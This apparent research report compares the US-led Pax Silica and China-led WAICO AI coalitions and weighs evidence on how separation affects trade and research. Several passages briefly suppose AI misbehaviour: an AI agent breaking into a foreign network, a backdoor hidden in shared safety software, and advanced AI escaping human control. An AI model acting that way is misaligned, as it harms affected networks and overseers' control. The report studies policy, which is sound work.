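The original 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. None of the 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The Chinese news site Qianlong reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

China's president, Xi Jinping, has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries, and centres for applying AI, run with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (IANS, *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics*, 2026). These offers would help a country with few AI specialists, but they do not include a supply of advanced chips, which China itself lacks.

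WAICO is based on a treaty, which gives it a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica has. But Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, notes that WAICO has no funding mechanism and no binding standards. WAICO is also very new. China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said that China was the first member to ratify it, according to the business news site Yicai. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the treaty took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the treaty and may have confused the two.

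Pax Silica has a less formal legal structure than the World AI Cooperation Organization, but its leading member, the United States, can decide who buys Nvidia's chips. If either coalition shuts a country out of AI, it will probably do so through American export licences or Chinese mineral licences, which each government can issue or refuse without consulting its partners.

### The warning against joining both

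Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO treaty in July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at WAICO's launch that the organization could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

In August, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post said that the State Department had drafted a letter telling countries to choose between rival AI initiatives, on the grounds that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter is addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, but the passages quoted concern the Pax Silica declaration. According to the draft, that declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The warning does not name China. Its wording suggests that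 a country that had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement would risk less by joining WAICO than one that had signed the Pax Silica declaration.

The draft letter was undated, and Reuters could not find out when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. The title of Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, says that the United States "tells" 35 countries to pick a side, which goes further than the evidence. The letter shows what some American officials want, but not that any country has lost its place.

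In August Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. If 24 of the world's roughly 193 countries had joined one group at random and 38 the other, about five would have joined both, so membership is more divided than chance would explain. A person familiar with the American position took the small overlap as a sign that most Pax Silica members had declined to back China's initiative, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. Some may have declined, but the overlap could also be small because Pax Silica recruits countries with chip factories, capital or minerals, while WAICO appeals to countries that want training. Japan, for example, had little reason to join WAICO even without American pressure.

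Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, replied to the San Francisco Declaration with *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which cites a finding by the American think tank CSIS that many middle powers are "joining everything". The membership of these two coalitions does not fit that finding, but CSIS was writing about the wider debate on AI regulation, which countries can join through many other bodies.

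### Countries with ties to both sides

Most members of Pax Silica cannot easily stop dealing with China. China is the largest trading partner of Australia, Japan and South Korea, and Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in Chinese factories. Membership also does not guarantee easy access to American chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration a day before the new American licensing rule, but the rule still covers it, along with the WAICO members Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. American officials evidently cared more about where chips might be diverted or rented out than about which coalition a country had joined.

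The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June. Its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), presents signing as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty and mentions a new law to strengthen European chip supplies. Before the EU joined, Elcano had argued that Europe had a strong asset in ASML but lacked a common industrial policy, which weakened its bargaining position. Signing as a bloc addresses this only partly, because the Dutch government still issues the export licences for ASML's machines.

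India joined Pax Silica at the time of its AI summit in February, where the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted exports of American systems (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Indian media presented Pax Silica as a chip partnership, but the State Department had always meant it to be more about AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). India has not joined WAICO, although it belongs to BRICS, one of the groups with which Xi promised to open a centre.

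The Gulf is divided between the two blocs. Qatar and the UAE are in Pax Silica's inner group, and Bahrain signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Oman is a founder of WAICO, and Iran joined two weeks later. The UAE has reason to stay close to Washington because its planned campus needs American chips and Iran has attacked data centres on its territory.

### Which layers are dividing

AI Central argues that a country can join both groups without contradiction because Pax Silica deals with minerals, chips and energy, while WAICO deals with standards and training. Shkurti Özdemir likewise expects states to align with different powers at different layers of the AI industry. But the two groups' roles partly overlap, because the AI Opportunity Statement also covers regulation, and both sides want other countries to build on their models.

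| Layer | What divides it | What the two sides still share |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Chinese export licences and suspended bans | Supplies from Chinese refineries |
| AI accelerators | American licences, Chinese orders to buy domestic chips | Few legal sales, some smuggled chips |
| Rented compute | The American rule of November 2026 | Small rentals, and some larger ones until February 2027 |
| Models | Few restrictions so far | Open-weight models |
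| Standards and rules | Separate plans in the two coalitions | International standards bodies in which both countries sit |

The rival blocs could most easily keep separate supplies of accelerators, because few companies make them and the US and Chinese governments both now want Chinese developers to use fewer of Nvidia's. Separating mineral supplies would be much harder. In 2024 China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Al Bayan, so Pax Silica's members will probably depend on China for years.

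Models are the most widely shared layer, since open-weight models can be downloaded without going through a port or customs. AI Central reports that Chinese models rose from about 11% of American firms' use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, before February to over 30%, and at one point reached 46%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who switch models readily, so the share across all American companies is probably lower. Still, many American companies are willing to use Chinese models, which AI Central says cost 60–90% less than the best American ones.

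Either government could try to stop this. In June, according to AI Central, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two of its models for about 18 days, and at least one American startup moved all its work to DeepSeek. Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models, according to the Reuters report on the draft letter. Neither government could recall weights that people abroad had already downloaded, but a ban on publishing new ones would gradually leave foreign users with outdated models.

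### Estimates of the cost

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) have published estimates of how much lower output would be in a divided world than it would have been without the division.

| Study | What causes the loss | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2021 | Less high-technology trade, workers and capital in less productive industries, slower spread of knowledge | About 5% of GDP for many countries |
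| IMF, 2023, trade barriers only | Higher costs as countries lose their best suppliers and customers | 0.2% to almost 7% of world output |
| IMF, 2023, with technological decoupling | Trade barriers and less shared technology | 8–12% of GDP for some countries |
| WTO, 2022 | Less trade, and less learning from foreign suppliers | Up to 12% in some regions |

The 2021 study is *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, by Cerdeiro and colleagues. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar and colleagues, 2023) gathers results from several models, so its figures are not fully independent of the others. Its range for trade is wide because the estimates depend on how many goods the barriers cover and how easily companies find new suppliers.

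*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022), the WTO study by Góes and Bekkers, assumes that companies learn from the foreign goods they use. Under that assumption, a country that stops buying from advanced suppliers improves more slowly every year. Poorer countries lose the most because they have the most to learn. By this reasoning, many of WAICO's members would lose more from a break than either of the two leading powers.

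None of these studies treats AI separately. They do not account for the fact that a few factories make nearly all accelerators, so a disruption there could cost more than the value of the chips traded suggests. But open-weight models and published papers can spread knowledge to countries that import no hardware, which would make the loss smaller than trade-based estimates suggest.

The largest uncertainty is how much growth AI will bring. Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and dividing the industry removes a fifth of the growth AI adds. After ten years, output would be about 2% lower than in an undivided world if AI would have added one percentage point to annual growth, and about 9% lower if it would have added five. The estimates also leave out war and sabotage, and any security benefit a government expects from holding back its rival.

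### Talks between Washington and Beijing

According to AI Central, the United States and China agreed in May to hold official talks on AI, including the risks of the most capable models and how to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups. After Trump and Xi met in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement of 26 September called it an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

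In November China's ambassador, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Washington is unlikely to accept, since it rejected global AI governance in February.

The dialogue has not slowed the division of the industry. Less than two months after announcing it, the United States restricted rented compute and signed the San Francisco Declaration. But rivals can discuss dangers while restricting trade. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, while CoCom still restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc. A channel for AI incidents could be useful even between fully separate industries. If a training run failed suspiciously or an AI agent broke into a foreign network, the affected government could ask whether it was an accident before treating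 it as an attack.

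## What separation does to research

Estimates of the cost of a divided world depend heavily on how much countries learn from each other. The First World War provides more direct evidence of this learning than a trade model can, because it suddenly cut scientists off from many of their foreign colleagues' work.

### The scientific split of 1914

In 1914 the leading scientific countries divided into two camps, the Allies (including Britain, France and later the United States) and the Central Powers (mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary). *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the effect on research, using the dates Harvard's librarians stamped on incoming journals to track how quickly access collapsed. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. The British journal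 *Nature* took 27 days instead of 10. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central Powers until 1926. They kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and still excluded them from about half in 1925.

Scientists largely stopped citing new work from the other camp, whose share of their citations fell by about 85% relative to the share of work from their own country. They had probably not seen the new papers. Hostility does not seem to be the main reason, because they kept citing the other camp's pre-war papers.

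To find the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues looked at how much each field in each country had relied on foreign frontier research before the war. They counted a paper as frontier research if it was among the 1% most cited in its field. American biochemists had made 32% of their frontier citations to work from the Central camp, mostly German, while American biologists had made only 6%. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed:

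**effect = (biochemists' output after 1914 − before) − (biologists' output after 1914 − before)**

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shortage of students. By this measure, American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in leading journals. Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on the other camp, published 55% fewer than if they had relied only on Italian frontier work. Scientists who depended on the other camp also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Their relative output had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

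The most productive scientists lost the most papers. The estimated effect of the top 1% of foreign papers was about twice that of the top 3%.

The war could have hurt some fields more than others for reasons unrelated to access. The results held when Iaria and colleagues adjusted for war deaths and left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. A larger limitation is that they compared scientists with each other and so did not measure how much world science slowed. If the leading journals had a fixed number of pages, for example, biologists may have filled some of the space that biochemists left.

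AI researchers today can download a foreign paper on the day it appears. A political break would therefore affect research mainly by limiting access to people, equipment and unpublished knowledge.

### American scientists with Chinese partners

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, institutions had disclosed investigations of 214 scientists, about 90% of them over links to China. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied how this affected American life scientists, who could still read any Chinese paper.

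One study compared 35,140 scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with partners in other foreign countries. After 2018, the China group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the other group's, and citations to its new papers fell by about 10%. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. The drop in citations may overstate the damage. A paper with a Chinese co-author probably attracts more Chinese readers, so losing the partner can reduce citations without making the science worse.

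There was only about one known investigation for every 160 scientists in the China group, so direct punishment can explain only a small part of the decline. In interviews, 12 scientists described lost funding, fewer Chinese students and colleagues, and a reluctance to start new projects with Chinese institutions. Some had lost time moving to other topics. Fields more affected by the investigations also grew more slowly in both countries, though this is only a correlation.

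The loss is much smaller than the one Iaria and colleagues found. This is plausible, since these scientists lost some of their partners and students but kept access to the literature. The full effect may also take longer to appear, because the data end in 2021, before many of the projects that scientists didn't start after 2018 would have produced papers.

### AI papers, patents and software

Three studies of AI research reach conclusions that seem to conflict. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined nearly 2 million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 and later papers that cited them. A simple count of joint papers would mostly reflect the size of each country. In 2021, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, which made up 5% of Italy's international collaborations. Tunisian researchers wrote only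 52 with French colleagues, but these made up 15% of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore calculated how many joint papers and citations each pair of countries would have if links formed at random, given each country's totals.

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than they did in 2000, but the number has fallen further below this random baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline rose from 1,000 joint papers to 3,000 while the actual number rose from 900 to 2,000. Joint papers would have more than doubled, but the shortfall would have grown from a tenth of the baseline to a third. So Gallo and colleagues can find the two countries drifting apart even though American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui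 and colleagues, 2025).

Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States in AI research and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. India, Singapore and South Korea moved towards China and away from the United States, yet all three have since joined Pax Silica, so the new coalitions do not simply follow older research ties.

In patents, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found little sign of decoupling. They trained a language model to recognise AI patents and applied it to American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023. It identified about 877,000 AI patents in the United States and 652,000 in China. For Chinese inventors, they then calculated this ratio for each year:

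**(citations of American patents ÷ American patents available) ÷ (citations of Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available)**

A value of 1 means that Chinese inventors are as likely to cite an American patent as a Chinese one. In a hypothetical case, if they made 10,000 citations to the 5 million available American patents and 40,000 to the 4 million Chinese ones, the ratio would be 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2.

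The ratio has generally risen since 2005, and so has the matching ratio for American inventors. However, Chinese AI inventors rely on American patents more than Chinese inventors in other fields do, while American AI inventors rely on Chinese patents less than American inventors in other fields do.

Many uncited Chinese patents could also raise the Chinese ratio by lowering the average number of citations per Chinese patent, but they would lower the American ratio, which rose too. The dates are a more serious problem. A patent is often granted about two years after the application, so few of the patents granted by 2023 describe work done under the chip controls of October 2022.

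*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) combines policy documents, papers and patents with records from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Developers who want to modify a project often make their own copy, called a fork. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 143 per 1,000 language-model projects associated with China and by 12 per 1,000 associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls on chips.

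Jin and colleagues claim only an association between American restrictions and Chinese openness. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls and drew developers everywhere to language models, which makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate. China had also promoted open-source software for years before the controls.

Jin and colleagues also found that American researchers use Chinese open-weight models about as readily as Chinese researchers do, and that Chinese developers widely use American ones. American patents almost never mention the Chinese models, even though researchers at American companies use them. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal caution keeps the models out of patents, in which case patents understate the connection.

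| Study | What it measures | Period | Ties between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and colleagues | Joint AI papers and citations | AI papers to 2021, citing papers to 2023 | Growing in number, but further below the random baseline |
| Fang and colleagues | Citations between patents | Patents granted to 2023 | Growing closer, with China relying more on the United States |
| Jin and colleagues | Copies of code, use of models | Includes years after the 2022 controls | Wide use of each other's open models |

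The studies differ partly because a joint paper requires two teams to work together, often with grants and visas, while a citation requires only reading and a fork requires only a download. Governments can obstruct joint work much more easily than reading. The studies also use different benchmarks. Gallo and colleagues ask whether ties are as strong as the two countries' size would predict, while Fang and colleagues ask how inventors treat foreign patents compared with domestic ones. Both findings can be correct, because the patent ratio can rise for years and still be below 1.

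### Barriers to researchers in 2026

In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published a rule for authors that seemed to exclude many Chinese institutions. The rule effectively barred Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports that on 25 March the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for the conference. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding travel to NeurIPS and said it would no longer count papers accepted there in its funding programmes.

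NeurIPS apologised the same day. The Transmitter reported that the conference's rule had linked to a US Treasury page covering more restrictions than it had to follow. NeurIPS blamed a "miscommunication" with its lawyers and corrected the link, so the widest version of the ban lasted only days. But NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* still bars anyone on the main American sanctions list and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes to be affiliated with them. Huawei and SMIC are on other American lists but apparently not this one, so the correction should have readmitted them.

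The Chinese response was broader than the American rule, which applied to particular institutions. Researchers lost travel money and recognition even if their employers were not under sanctions.

Chinese researchers may not follow such calls. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that they submitted more papers than anyone else to IJCAI, another large AI conference, even though the China Computer Federation had lowered the conference's ranking. Visa problems then kept authors from attending, but the conference was in Germany, so American policy was not directly responsible. NeurIPS has scheduled 48 December workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026), so authors who cannot get an American visa can at least apply to those in Sydney or Paris.

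American funding rules have also tightened. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university computer science research, used to approve work with restricted Chinese institutions case by case. In July it moved to ban all work with these institutions and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). If researchers react as they did to the NIH investigations, the ban will also discourage work with institutions that are not on any list.

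The two governments still have an agreement on scientific cooperation, which Lim (2024) describes as the first they signed after normalising relations. They renewed it in December 2024 but limited it to basic research.

There is less public evidence of travel limits on AI staff. The Standard reports that China barred two executives of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, from leaving while regulators reviewed its $2 billion sale to Meta. That case concerned a takeover, so it does not establish a general rule for AI researchers.

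The United States and China each restrict access to the other's models, but only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and China requires companies to get approval before offering chatbots to the public. In early 2025 several American states, including Texas and New York, banned DeepSeek from government devices. These restrictions do not stop an American university from downloading DeepSeek's weights, or a Chinese one from downloading American open models. Researchers lose more when a company keeps its best model closed, because they can neither inspect it nor build on it.

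### What slows research and what may speed it up

Suppose two blocs have 100 research teams each. If they share their results, the teams can work on 200 different problems and everyone can use all 200 answers. If they stop sharing and both work on 40 of the same problems, they solve only 160 between them, a fifth fewer. Lost access has a larger effect than duplicated work in this example, because each bloc can now use only 100 answers, half as many as before.

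Evidence from the First World War suggests that duplication may be even less of a problem. Iaria and colleagues found that the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, so scientists seem to have moved towards different questions instead of repeating each other's work.

AI researchers cut off from a rival bloc lose far less than half of the work they could use, because they can still read its papers and use its open models. China loses more from its shortage of chips than from this separation. Both China and the United States also lose knowledge that people pass on by working together, such as which experiments failed. Such contact seems to have helped computing in East Germany and Hungary when CoCom restricted Western exports to them.

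Smaller markets can also slow research by leaving less money for it. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model must earn $10 from each of 100 million users to recover the cost, but $20 from each if it has only 50 million. A smaller market matters less while demand exceeds supply, as it does for Nvidia's chips.

Rivalry can help research by bringing in public money. The year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget. But this benefit doesn't necessarily depend on separation, because governments can compete and spend heavily while their scientists still read each other's papers and attend the same conferences.

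The best argument that separation speeds up research is that shortages push developers to use compute more efficiently. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers focused more on methods such as compressing models and adapting them with less compute. Chinese developers publish much of this work, so the rest of the world can use it too.

However, developers have strong reasons to save compute even without an embargo. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. American groups with legal access to the best chips contributed to this drop. For example, vLLM, a free program that began at the University of California, Berkeley, lets the same hardware handle two to four times as much work. Efficient methods do not remove the advantage of having more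 chips. If a new method halves the compute that everyone needs, a developer with four times as many chips can still run four times as many experiments.

Separation probably slows China at first, mainly by limiting its compute, and slows the United States much less. The effect on the world's total progress is harder to judge, because the best studies compare groups of scientists with each other.

### Safety research between rivals

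Rival states have more reason to share AI safety research than any other kind, since an accident in one country could harm another. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. Most American safety papers, though, have no foreign co-author.

The Cold War provides precedents for cooperation between rivals. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify arms control agreements. Each benefited when the other had better control of its weapons.

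Sharing AI safety research with a rival can carry risks. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it both safer and more useful, so the rival could gain capability from joint work. Tests of whether a model can help design biological weapons may reveal secrets about those weapons. A partner could also hide a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour two areas: agreed safety protocols and methods for verifying what another party is doing with AI. Verification particularly needs both sides to take part. For example, China might trust location checks on chips more if its own engineers had helped design them.

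Broad research bans could obstruct this work even if governments want it to continue. A safety researcher may avoid a permitted Chinese partner, as the life scientists did, because the relationship could later lead to an investigation.

### Would slower progress be better?

People who think advanced AI could escape human control, such as MIRI's researchers, often favor delay because it gives governments and scientists more time. On this view, a year's delay in building the most capable systems could be worth far more than having their products a year sooner.

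The opposite view is that delay also harms people. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, delay will mean that some patients die who would have lived, and poorer countries will wait longer for growth. Many people in Washington and Beijing would also consider it dangerous to slow down if the other country kept going.

Even for someone who wants delay, separation is useful only if it slows dangerous capabilities more than safety work. Suppose that developers will reach a dangerous capability in five years and that researchers need six years to learn to control it, which is a year too late. If separation slows capability research by 20%, the dangerous system takes 6.25 years. Safety research will finish in time if it continues at full speed, but if it slows by 30%, it will take 8.6 years and finish more than two years late. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured the two effects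 separately.

Separation could harm safety research more than capability research. Companies have a commercial reason to replace lost chips and partners in capability research, but less reason to replace a foreign colleague who was checking their safety methods. Pressure to stay ahead may also lead them to shorten safety tests. On the other hand, a compute shortage directly limits the largest training runs, while some safety work needs little compute.

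An agreement between the two powers could limit the largest training runs on both sides while their safety researchers continued to work together. Export controls and research bans mostly slow one side, and the leader can use the extra time either to test more carefully or to extend its lead.
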